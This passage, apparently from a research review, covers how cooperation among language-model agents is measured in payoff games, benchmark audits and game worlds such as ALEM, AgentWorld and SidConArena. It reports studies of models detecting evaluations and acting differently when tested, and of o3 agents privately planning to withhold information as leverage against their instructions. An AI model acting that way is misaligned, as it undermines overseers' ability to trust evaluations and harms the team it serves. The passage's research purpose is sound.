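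| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma: largest change in cooperation | Social network: change in like-minded interaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 points | 0.194 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 points | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 points | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek | 7.7 points | 0.023 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the model most sensitive to wording in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the least sensitive in the network, so a team that found its model robust to wording in one testbed would have to check again in the next. The network changes for Claude and DeepSeek were not statistically significant, and the DeepSeek figures come from different versions, V3.2 in the game and V4 Flash in the network.

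In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same team argues that checking results gets harder as simulations become more open-ended, and their own two papers illustrate this. The effect of layout on GPT-5.2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma was 76 points in the first paper, from May, and 75 in the second, from October. The results for the social network were less stable. In May, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five increased like-minded interaction, while changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In October, the activity rate had a significant effect and the number of posts did not. The settings may have differed between the papers, but each paper alone would have given readers a different idea of what matters in the simulation.

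The numbers in the payoff table can affect a model's choices, as can the wording. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) examines the effects of changing the size of the payoffs or translating the prompt. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves defection as the dominant choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a model's cooperation rate changes anyway, researchers can't tell from one table whether the rate reflects a stable trait or the particular numbers used.

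### The games appear in training data

Gemini 3 Flash recognised an unnamed Prisoner's Dilemma in CoopEval, so models may be recalling a textbook answer instead of working one out. Nie, Luo and colleagues tested this possibility in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that answered textbook games perfectly. They generated random payoff tables for games of pure conflict and asked the model for an equilibrium strategy for each player. It solved 34% of the tables with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

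Nie and colleagues scored each answer by adding up what each player could gain by switching to its best reply, then dividing by twice the range of payoffs. In matching pennies, the first player wins a point from the second if their coins match and loses a point to the second if they don't. In equilibrium, both players show heads half the time. If the model gets the second player right but has the first player show heads 60% of the time, the second player could gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per round by always showing tails. Payoffs range from −1 to 1, so the score is 0.2/4 = 0.05, which passes because it is below the threshold of 0.10. If the model had the first player always show heads, the score would be 0.25 and the answer would fail. The model had four attempts at each payoff table and needed to pass only once.

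The experiment probably overstates the role of memory. Playing well on random tables often requires randomising with precise probabilities, whereas a Prisoner's Dilemma has a dominant action, so the new games were harder as well as unfamiliar. Results from a small model are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The model could also learn the skill, since after training on tables with two and three options it solved 61% of those with five.

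*CHBench* (2025) defends classic games on different grounds, arguing that each is a class of payoff tables, so no particular table can leak into the training data. This doesn't help much with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is dominant in every table and a model only has to recognise the type of game. But CHBench also includes 11 randomly generated games, which do address the problem. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) points to tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which models that had presumably read the same literature played in very different styles and adapted to their opponents. Recall of that literature doesn't easily explain these differences, though differences in training might produce them without any reasoning during the game.

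Developers can also expose models to these games deliberately. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and similar games, randomly changing the payoffs while preserving each game's structure. If developers adopt such training widely, results from the Prisoner's Dilemma will be weaker evidence of how models handle an unfamiliar dilemma, because the models will have practised the game. Large game worlds have a similar problem, which is why Tessera and colleagues tested for prior knowledge in ALEM.

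### Agents may cooperate for lack of strategy

If an agent can't pursue a goal competently, its cooperation may be unintentional. Tilli worries that researchers will take such cooperation as a sign of safety, and that the cooperation will disappear as agents improve.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) provides good evidence that this happens. It uses a game designed to study climate policy, in which a group pays into a common fund and risks a collective loss if the fund falls short. The higher the risk, the more reason there is to pay. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, played the game at different levels of risk. Several kept contributing the same amount as the risk changed, even though, when the researchers separately asked them to rank the two choices, they ranked them correctly and changed the ranking with the risk.

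*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) attributes this cooperation to training. Developers reward chatbots for being helpful and agreeable to users, and that reward doesn't depend on what a simulated fisher gains or loses. The model therefore cooperates as an assistant would, whatever the consequences inside the simulation. The paper accepts that a trained model could in principle still pursue a goal that depends on its situation, so the explanation doesn't prove that models can't be strategic.

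Some models are clearly strategic. The recent models in CoopEval defected in single-round games, and Tewolde and colleagues report that models justified most of their decisions at least partly by their own payoffs and the strategic equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round of Affonso's game also looks strategic. Tilli's objection therefore applies to only some models, and an experimenter has to find out which ones.

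Small games make it easier to see whether an agent adapts its strategy when the game changes. The fixed contributions in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* stood out because the researchers could vary one number and calculate the best response each time. In a simulated town, an agent that always helps its neighbours might seem thoughtful, because nobody would know what a strategic agent would have done instead.

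### Models may notice the test

A bare payoff table with actions called "A0" and "A1" doesn't look like anything a customer would send. If a model recognises that it is being tested, it might cooperate more in order to pass, or defect more because nothing real is at stake.

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real conversations and coding sessions. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real transcript, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three closed-source families the newest model did best. The transcripts came mostly from short questions and coding tasks, so the study doesn't show how often models spot a test in a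 multi-agent game. It also measures what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they think about unprompted.

GT-HarmBench checked whether models recognised without prompting that they were being tested. An LLM judge read 2,666 reasoning records from ten models and flagged only nine in which the model seemed to recognise the test and adjust its behaviour. This is mildly reassuring, but half of the models provided only summaries of their reasoning. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, which is why Li and colleagues treat stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness.

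It is also unclear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting results. In one experiment, inserting thoughts about being tested into a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly. In another, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

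Tilli expects the risk to be greatest in simulations that look least like the settings where agents now work. These would include payoff tables, but also many richer testbeds, such as those where language models play medieval villagers. A model would have less reason to be suspicious in a realistic office or with an actual customer.

### An audit of one set of games

The software that runs the games can also cause problems. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked the results in the first release of their own benchmark against the raw transcripts and withdrew several of the main findings. In the benchmark, seven models played 1,855 games of five kinds, including a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a bluffing game and an auction.

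The most damaging error came from a limit on response length. Models that reasoned at length often reached the limit before giving an answer. The program that processed the answers then filled in a fixed move and recorded it as the model's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the fixed move was defection, and it made up 78% of the moves recorded for the model Kimi K2. The first release had praised Kimi K2 for "strategic defection timing". In the auction the fixed move happened to be the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no answer was recorded as bidding perfectly. The error also distorted the ratings of other models, because they had been playing against these fixed moves.

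Another error concerned the equilibrium of the bluffing game. Each player draws a secret number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and decides which claims to challenge. Catching a bluff earns 4 points, and a false accusation loses 2. If p is the chance that a claim is a bluff, a challenge breaks even when 4p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3.

In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A claim of 6 comes from a bluffer with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and from an honest player with probability 1/6. One in three claims of 6 is therefore a bluff, which is the break-even point. Among players with a 3 or lower, those with a 1 or 2 bluff, so the group's bluff rate is 2/3.

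The first release had instead compared this group with a target of 0.340, which Pechon-Elkins and Chun had derived from payoffs that the software never used. It reported that models converged on that target. The apparent convergence came largely from the program's fixed moves, which were never bluffs and so lowered the average bluff rate. Among the models' own answers, the rate stayed between 0.48 and 0.64 and did not settle on either target.

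The last of these errors reversed a finding about wording. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had described the bluffing game in three ways and reported that two models stopped bluffing altogether under the two new descriptions. In fact, the analysis program had looked for an entry in the logs that those versions didn't write, and had turned the missing data into zeros. The corrected rates, again for players with a 3 or lower, are:

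| Description of the game | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original story | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal description | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Payoffs only | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The wording had a very large effect on one model and none on the other. The cause is less certain because each result comes from ten games, only the original story used the word "bluff", and the new descriptions reminded players each round which claims were legal.

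The audit shows how easily even a small benchmark can go wrong. A careless default made Kimi K2 appear to have a strategic personality, and the summary statistics did not reveal the error. But the audit also shows why small games are worth keeping. Pechon-Elkins and Chun could replace the wrong target because a computer can solve the game exactly, and no such solution exists for a simulated town. They found the empty answers by reading raw responses. Any testbed can store these, but empty answers would be harder to notice in a large world, where an agent that stands still because its response was empty looks just like one that decided to wait. Repeating the work would also be cheap, since the original games cost about $80 to run.

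Being easy to check is no guarantee that anyone checks, of course. The first release contained all three errors.

### Testing properties instead of scenarios

Tilli criticizes simple games but doesn't call for complex ones, because complex scenarios make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. GovSim has this problem because its survival rate partly measures foresight.

Tilli proposes breaking cooperative behaviour down into properties of the agent and studying them one at a time. The essay lists more than two dozen candidates, including altruism, spite, the ability to judge whether a partner is trustworthy, keeping commitments even when doing so is to the agent's disadvantage, following norms, and how easily others can exploit the agent. Researchers would study how a property affects what happens when agents interact, as Piatti and colleagues did when they prompted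 agents to consider what would happen if everybody overfished. They would also measure how far a given agent has the property.

To test whether an agent keeps commitments, for example, a researcher could use a delivery date, a promise to a colleague, a price quote and a ceasefire, and vary the wording of each. The tasks can all be simple. If the agent keeps its word in all of them, the result doesn't depend on a single story. Tilli also thinks at least some tasks of this kind would be harder to recognise as tests.

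The weak point is predicting behaviour from properties. The models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* would have passed a test of whether they could rank the choices, but their contributions didn't follow the ranking. A researcher would also have to test whether models tend to act on the ranking. Tilli notes that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. The list of properties could also be incomplete or badly defined, which Tilli acknowledges might make earlier results obsolete.

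Tilli therefore keeps a limited role for simulations. Researchers would use the agents' properties to predict how an interaction should turn out, then run the scenario to check the prediction. A failed prediction would show that the list of properties was incomplete. This seems a better use of a rich environment than simply measuring a cooperation score in it, but it first requires reliable measurements of the properties, and Tilli names no existing test for most of them.

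### How far the field has moved

Simple games remain common. One literature search from about 2025 narrowed 500 papers to 32 multi-agent evaluations of language models. Of these, 26 measured failures of coordination among agents with the same goal. About half covered conflict, mostly through small economic games or party games. Only five covered collusion, all using party games such as Avalon and Werewolf. The rules of these games call for players to deceive one another, so a high score shows that an agent can collude, but not that it tends to. The search found no multi-agent tests for most of the dangers that AI developers monitor, such as cyberattacks.

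A good deal of richer work has come out since then, but little of it is reflected in popular leaderboards. Tewolde and colleagues found two multi-agent entries on these leaderboards in April 2026. One was Vending-Bench, in which agents run a vending-machine business, and the other was a group of knowledge tests about finance, which involve little interaction if any. Researchers also still use payoff tables. Affonso ran 51,906 trials with them in 2026, and all of the stories in GT-HarmBench are based on them.

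The clearest demand for richer environments comes from funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, sets five requirements for a testbed. It should be scalable, with a realistic number of agents and a suitable variety of tools. It should be high-fidelity, capturing how frontier agents behave rather than a coarse abstraction of them. It should also be externally valid, safe enough for researchers to study dangerous group behaviour while containing it, and reproducible, so that they can compare methods.

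Payoff-matrix games are safe and reproducible, and they can use frontier models, but they lack the tools, long memories and communication channels that the foundation wants to see. Live deployments have all of these but are hard to repeat or contain. It is also hard to achieve both scale and fidelity, because large populations of frontier agents are expensive. The foundation suggests using smaller models instead, though someone would then have to show that they behave like the large ones.

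External validity is the most demanding of the five. The foundation asks for a principled account of the deployment conditions under which a testbed's results should and should not be trusted, and it invites researchers to use data from real deployments to provide one. It doesn't ask that the testbed look realistic, so a simple game whose results had predicted agents' behaviour in deployment would be more valid than a lifelike simulated town whose results nobody had checked against real deployments.

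## Large rule-bound worlds with built-in scores

A program-generated game world can give agents tools, memory and a way to talk while remaining repeatable. The program draws a map from a random seed, carries out every action by fixed rules and counts the points. Researchers can put two models in the same world, or change one rule and run it again. The payoffs no longer fit in a table, but the designers still decide what earns a reward. In ALEM, for example, Tessera and colleagues can make cooperation harder without changing anything on the map.

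### How ALEM works

Three agents, a forager, a miner and a warrior, start on the surface of a world with nine levels. They gather wood and ore, craft tools, fight monsters and look for the ladder to the next level, and they have to eat, drink and sleep. At every step, each agent reads a description of its surroundings, its last eight observations and actions, and its teammates' recent messages, then picks one action. It may also broadcast a message of up to 400 characters and write itself a private note. An episode lasts up to 10,000 steps but ends early if all three die.

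Some objects in this world need more than one agent. In a simultaneous task, two or three agents must stand on different sides of the same tree, rock or monster, face it and act in the same step. If a teammate is in the way, the agent hits the teammate instead. Some of these tasks fail unless everyone takes part. A single agent can complete others, but acting together earns a bonus, much like in a Stag Hunt. In a handover task, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a few steps, or the site resets. The same kind of rock may need one agent in one episode and three in the next.

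The three roles follow a rule that Tessera and colleagues call soft specialisation. Any agent may attempt any job, but only the specialist always succeeds. A miner never fails to make a pickaxe, whereas a warrior succeeds with probability 1 − α, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the difficulty of coordination throughout the world. The warrior therefore needs 1/(1 − α) attempts on average, which is 1.4 on Easy, 2.5 on Medium and 10 on Hard. The same number controls other conditions for working together:

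| | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specialist's chance of success | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of failing alone at an optional joint task | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Time limit for a handover (varies by task) | 9–17 steps | 5–10 steps | 3–6 steps |

A higher α also makes a task more likely to need all three agents instead of two. The terrain and the number of joint tasks stay the same. This control is similar to adding a fine in the fishing game while leaving everything else alone, but in a far larger world. But α changes four things at once, so a lower score on Hard doesn't show which of them was responsible.

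### Base scores and coordination scores

ALEM's list of achievements has 93 entries, from collecting wood to defeating a necromancer. A team earns the reward for each achievement once per episode, whichever agent unlocks it. Ordinary achievements are worth up to 217 points in total and coordination achievements up to 159. Tessera and colleagues report each kind as a percentage of its own maximum. They tested 13 models, each in a team of three copies, and added several reference points:

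| Team | Easy: base | Easy: coordination | Hard: base | Hard: coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 18.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.6% | 8.6% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Agents trained in ALEM for 1 billion steps | 21.0% | 22.0% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Scripted policy | 27.1% | 36.5% | 7.3% | 17.0% |
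| Three people | 25.3% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 18.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the second-best base score on Hard, but its coordination score was lower than the 9.5% reached by Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.4 traded resources with its teammates 48.9 times per run, more than any other model and well above the 29.3 of top-ranked Gemini, but it was weak at tasks that require several agents to be in the right places at the right time. A single total would not show this weakness, because GPT-5.4 ranks second overall.

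Gemini matched the trained agents' coordination score on Hard, which is impressive because they had learned by reinforcement learning inside ALEM and Gemini had only written instructions. After 100 million steps, a tenth of the training, the best of the trained agents had scored only 5.6%. The scripted policy, a hand-written program that can see the whole world and every task's requirements, beats all the models on Easy but does worse than Gemini on Hard, so it isn't an upper limit. The human players were three of the researchers, who played one session on Easy and one on Hard. On Hard they played only 455 of the 10,000 steps and nobody died, so they could presumably have scored a good deal more with more time. However, they had helped design the game, so they aren't typical players.

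The difficulty setting works as intended for the trained agents, whose total score fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. The language models, however, averaged about 6% on all three settings. Tessera and colleagues suggest that most models coordinate too unreliably for the tighter conditions to make much difference. If so, the difficulty setting that makes ALEM so well controlled was of little use for studying most of the models tested, though it should become more useful as models improve.

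To test whether working with others is what makes ALEM hard, Tessera and colleagues compared Gemma 4 31B's base scores in four versions of the same world. The model scored 12.8% alone, 11.4% with teammates, 10.1% with specialised roles as well, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. They conclude that the multi-agent structure adds difficulty of its own. However, an agent that spends time on joint tasks has less time for ordinary achievements, so its base score could fall even if the joint tasks were easy.

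### Communication, notes and mixed teams

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the scaffold one at a time. The table shows coordination scores on Hard.

| Scaffold | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7% | 5.5% |

Removing messages hurt coordination most. Base scores changed little, falling from 13.8% to 11.6% for Gemini and rising from 7.3% to 8.3% for Gemma. Messages therefore seem to help with the joint tasks but not with general progress.

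To see what the agents used their messages for, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash label 7,167 messages, notes and pieces of reasoning without telling it which model had written them. Timing came up in 35.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's messages and 21.7% of Gemma's, which may partly explain why Gemini did better at tasks that need simultaneous action. On Hard, fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question. The agents mostly announced what they were doing or told each other what to do.

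The two models also used their private notes differently. Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan 68.7% of the time, compared with 32.5% for Gemma. Gemma's notes often repeated positions and health levels that the next observation would show anyway. This might be why losing the notes mattered more for Gemini.

Agents will often work with partners built on other models, so Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams. They compared each team's score with the average of its three models' scores in single-model teams. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B and Gemma 4 31B had scored 17.5%, 9.5% and 8.8% on coordination, an average of 11.9%. Together they scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner. All six mixed teams scored below their average on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points overall, while base scores rose by 1.1 points.

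Tessera and colleagues suggest that the models may have had trouble combining their different ways of communicating and planning. But the average may be the wrong baseline, because if a task needs all three agents, a team may do only as well as its weakest member. Three of the six mixed teams did better than their weakest member's own team and three did worse, one of them by only 0.2 points. With only ten runs for most teams, it's too early to conclude that mixing models itself causes a problem.

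### Prior knowledge of the game

ALEM takes its recipes and monsters from an existing game called Craftax, which the models may have read about in training. Tessera and colleagues tested how far this knowledge could take Gemma 4 31B on Hard by varying how much the prompt explained:

| Information in the prompt | Base | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of actions and names of achievements | 7.1% | 1.8% |
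| The above, plus a guide to survival, crafting and roles | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| The above, plus rules for joint tasks and cues during play | 7.3% | 8.8% |

Gemma scored 0.7% in ALEM with a full guide to the ordinary game, so knowing that game isn't enough to coordinate. This result addresses the concern that scores reflect training data better than most payoff-matrix studies can. It is less informative about the base scores, which memory of Craftax may have raised in all three conditions.

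ALEM's cues tell an agent how many teammates each visible object needs and which side of the object the agent is on. In the same test, Gemma hardly coordinated at all without the cues and the rules for joint tasks, even though it could still talk to its teammates. The main results therefore show how well agents carry out joint tasks that the program has pointed out to them, but much less about whether agents would notice on their own that a task needs more than one agent.

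Gemma's base score also fell, from 10.1% to 7.3%, when it learned how the joint tasks worked. The world was no harder, so the drop supports the idea that agents give up ordinary achievements to pursue joint ones.

ALEM's teams are small, but *CREW-Wildfire* (Hyun, Waytowich and Chen, 2025) can run more than 2,000 agents in a generated world. Drones look for fires but can't put them out, bulldozers clear vegetation, and helicopters carry firefighters to places too far to reach on foot. The fire spreads according to slope, wind and moisture, and the program scores the damage and the safety of agents and civilians. Existing multi-agent systems could work together on the simple levels but often failed when they had to coordinate precisely in real time or change their plans. Language models also translate the map into text and the agents' orders into movements, so a translation error could look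 like bad teamwork.

### AgentWorld and its measure of collaboration

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks that five people wrote by hand, whereas a program generates the tasks in ALEM. The tasks are set in an existing online role-playing game, and each has 3 to 20 agents with different skills and a limit of 25 to 55 rounds. An agent makes one move per round, and the software carries out the steps involved. For example, "attack" covers walking to the monster, fighting it and collecting what it drops. Agents see only their own surroundings and have to learn everything else through chat. At the end, a short program checks whether the team succeeded.

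Gemini 3 Flash did best, solving 52 of the 100 tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 45, GPT-5 Mini 36, and DeepSeek R1-70B 20. None of the four solved the hardest 27%. GPT-5 Mini sent 44.1 messages per task, four times as many as Gemini, but solved fewer tasks. Shu and colleagues sorted 61 communication errors by Gemini's agents. The largest group, with 23 errors, consisted of messages that were out of date or redundant, such as asking for sticks after the wizard had already made the staff.

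A success rate doesn't show whether the agents worked together, since one agent might have done everything. Shu and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, causal collaboration effectiveness. Their simplest task shows how it works. A lumberjack cuts logs, a woodworker turns each log into four sticks, and a wizard needs five sticks and a bead to make a magic staff. The measure works backwards from the result:

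1. GPT-4.1 reads the record of the whole task and picks out the action that achieved the objective, in this case crafting the staff.
2. It looks at the last round and decides whether each action there helped make any of the chosen actions possible. Making sticks counts, and so does a useful message or a walk to the meeting point.
3. It adds the actions that helped to the chosen set, then does the same for the round before, and so on back to the first round.
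4. The score is the number of chosen actions divided by the number of actions that all the agents took.

In one run of the staff task, 12 of the 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44.4%. A team that fails scores zero.

Shu and colleagues' conclusion that less than a third of actions contribute to success, even for the best model, is misleading because it rests on average scores that count every failed task as zero. Gemini averaged 0.320 over all tasks, but on the tasks it solved, 61% of its actions contributed, compared with 65% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 57% for GPT-5 Mini. DeepSeek averaged 0.125 and solved 20% of the tasks, which implies about 63% on those it solved. The models therefore wasted similar shares of their actions when they succeeded, and their averages differ almost entirely because they succeeded at different rates. DeepSeek may have solved mainly the easier tasks, so even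 the figures for solved tasks aren't a fair ranking of efficiency.

The judgements behind the measure seem fairly reliable. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 actions, and two other LLM judges ranked the four models in the same order. It is less clear that the measure captures collaboration. GPT-4.1 is instructed to count any action that was even somewhat helpful, so the score is an upper bound on useful work. An agent that carries logs one at a time could get credit for every trip. A team can also score well when a few members do most of the work, though Shu and colleagues define a version for individual agents that would show this.

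They also ran Gemini 3 Flash under different conditions. One agent with everybody's skills and belongings solved 28.6% of tasks, a team that couldn't communicate solved 22.9%, and a team whose coordinator could read every message solved 60.0%. These results are only roughly comparable with the ordinary team's 52.0%, because they probably come from a smaller set of tasks. Figures such as 28.6% and 22.9% can't come from running 100 tasks once each, but they match 10 and 8 tasks out of 35, the number Shu and colleagues used for other checks. The ordinary team solved 54.3% of those 35 tasks, so the benefit of communication is large whichever figure is used.

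AgentWorld measures more than collaboration. In the other checks, success fell from 54.3% to 29.4% when the agents had no guide to recipes and locations, nearly as large a drop as from losing communication. With 10 rounds instead of 50, the team still solved 37.1% of the tasks, so many of the tasks it could solve were fairly quick, despite the benchmark's emphasis on long-term collaboration.

### Separating willingness from ability

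When a team fails in ALEM or AgentWorld, the score doesn't show whether its members were unable to help one another or chose not to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a much smaller world to distinguish the two. Ten agents hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public list shows who has what. Agents can request and send as much as they like, and senders keep their own copy, so an agent loses nothing by helping.

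An agent earns revenue only from the tasks it completes, so it gains nothing directly by helping others, but every agent is instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. This isn't a social dilemma, because no agent gains anything by refusing to help.

An agent that requests its missing pieces in one round and submits the finished tasks in the next completes two tasks every two rounds. At that rate, 10 agents can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds, which is the estimated best possible result. A program that follows this policy averages 204, slightly more because information spreads and later tasks sometimes need no requests.

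Yadav and colleagues then had a program take over one half of the exchange at a time. To test willingness, the program sends all the requests, and the model mainly has to decide whether to answer them. To test ability, the program answers all the requests, so the model only has to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. The table gives results for five of their eight models as percentages of the best possible result.

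| Model | Nothing automated | Answers automated (ability) | Requests automated (willingness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6% | 95.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 25.6% | 86.4% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both did poorly in the first column, but the other columns suggest opposite problems with teamwork. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests readily but was bad at requesting what it needed, while o3 could do the job but didn't share.

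The results for o3-mini raise a doubt about the method. With nothing automated, it answered 94.6% of the requests it received, so it seemed willing to help. Its result dropped to 17.2% when the program took over the requests. The program asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, so agents may receive far more requests than usual. Some models may handle that volume badly, which would be a failure of ability rather than willingness.

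The evidence against o3 is stronger because Yadav and colleagues also read the private thoughts that agents wrote before acting. They classified 39.3% of o3's thoughts as open plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the rules include no market. Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders always keep their copy, so this agent seems to have misunderstood the rules, and some of o3's apparent unwillingness may have been confusion.

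The output of o3 nearly tripled when agents earned a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece they shared. It rose by 83% when the instructions told agents the best policy, which was to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit promptly. The explicit policy worked better than the bonus for GPT-5 mini. Hiding the other agents' earnings, other public messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts helped most models but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

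Yadav and colleagues also report that more capable models were no more cooperative. With only eight models, the study can rule out at most a strong relationship between capability and cooperation. All eight date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are little evidence about current models. The method is more useful than the ranking, and researchers could apply it in ALEM, for instance by giving GPT-5.4 two scripted teammates that always turn up when asked. If its coordination score rose sharply, its own ability to take part in joint tasks would not have been the main problem.

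### Trading in SidConArena

The worlds described so far give agents a common goal. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) adapts the board game Sidereal Confluence, in which players need one another but are scored only on their own wealth. Each player has converters that turn some resources into others, but never starts a turn with enough of the right resources to run them all, so two players can both gain from a trade.

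Each turn begins with negotiation, in which agents talk freely in ordinary language and propose trades. The program carries out a trade once both sides accept it. Agents then choose which converters to run. Finally, they make secret bids for colonies and technologies, using a resource called Ships as money. The highest bidder chooses first and pays its full bid, so an agent that bids 5 Ships and takes an item with a minimum price of 2 pays 3 extra for first choice. Each player's final score is the total value of what it holds at the end of the game.

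Feng and colleagues ran games in which one model controlled every player, as well as a 20-game tournament between different models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best when playing against copies of themselves, and GPT-4o mini did poorly. GLM-4.7 was also weak, although it is newer than GPT-5. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that 20 games with chance elements and unequal starting positions are too few for a precise ranking.

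The transcripts show more about how agents bargain. In one example, an agent with a scarce technology token that several others wanted accepted the first offer without asking for more. Feng and colleagues describe such bargaining as passive and overly polite. Whether it is a failure depends on whom the agent works for. The buyer gains what the seller loses, so the group as a whole may be no worse off, but a company that had sent the agent to sell the token would lose out.

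The agents also tended to save resources early when they should have been investing in production. Each decision looked sensible by itself, but the agents reached the end of the game with little capacity to earn points. Scoring each decision separately would probably not have revealed this problem, which is a good reason to run whole games.

Feng and colleagues also argue that agents misjudge the value of Ships, but their evidence for this is less convincing. The rules list a Ship at 1 point, yet GPT-4o mini gave resources worth 3 points for one, and Claude Opus 4 offered resources worth 2. However, agents also use Ships to bid for colonies and technologies, which can keep producing resources until the end of the game. The researchers' own formula for an agent's prospects includes this future production. If an extra Ship wins a valuable auction, it may well be worth 3 points. We can't tell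 whether these were mistakes without knowing what the buyers did with their Ships and how they finished.

### Newer models, and what the designers decide

None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in the ALEM experiments date from spring 2026, and Tessera and colleagues, who keep a leaderboard on the project's website, tested no Claude models. Shu and colleagues have added two smaller models to their AgentWorld results, but neither Muse-Glimmer-30B (38.0%) nor Gemma 4 26B (a provisional 34.7%) beats Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models are appearing in other benchmarks, such as *MAC-Bench* (November 2026), which tests teams built on GPT-6 Luna on 48 tasks in business and software engineering. Those tasks are too different from ALEM's to predict how GPT-6 Luna would do there, and *MAC-Bench* switches off the model's reasoning, which lowered coordination scores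 in ALEM.

A more basic limit, which better models won't remove, is that the designers choose the goals and how much each is worth. On ALEM's Hard setting, GPT-5.4 leads Gemma 4 31B by 8.6% to 8.0% in total score because base achievements carry 58% of the points. If base and coordination counted equally, the two would be nearly tied at 8.0% and 8.1%. Neither weighting is wrong, but calling a model "second-best" means little unless readers know which weighting the designers chose.

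The list of achievements also leaves out some forms of cooperation. Agents in ALEM get no achievement for reviving a fallen teammate or giving it food. Gemini revived teammates 6.9 times per run and GPT-5.4 did so 3.4 times, but this affected their scores only through what the survivors did next. A new way of sharing work would also count only if it unlocked something on the list. Researchers can find such behaviour in the logs, as Tessera and colleagues did with trades and revivals, but only if they think to look for it.

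The designers also choose the instructions, and in ALEM and AgentWorld they prompt agents to work together towards a stated goal. The results therefore mainly measure capability, and give little evidence of whether an agent would cooperate without being told to or when it could gain by cheating. SidConArena gives agents competing interests, but the program enforces every trade, so agents cannot yet break their word. Feng and colleagues leave non-binding promises, reputation and betrayal to future versions.

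## Social scenarios played in natural language: the Concordia contest

Agents in SidConArena can talk freely, but they can act only through moves that the designers programmed, such as trades and bids. In Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind, an agent instead describes its intended action in ordinary English, and a language model decides what happens. In 2024 researchers used Concordia for a contest at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, to test whether agents could cooperate with partners they had never met.

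### How the game master works

The idea comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which one participant, the game master, describes the world and decides whether the players' plans succeed. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023), in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*, gave this job to a language model. When an agent writes something like "Alex makes breakfast", the game master answers four questions:

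1. What is the state of the world?
2. Given that state, what happens as a result of the agent's attempt?
3. What do the players notice?
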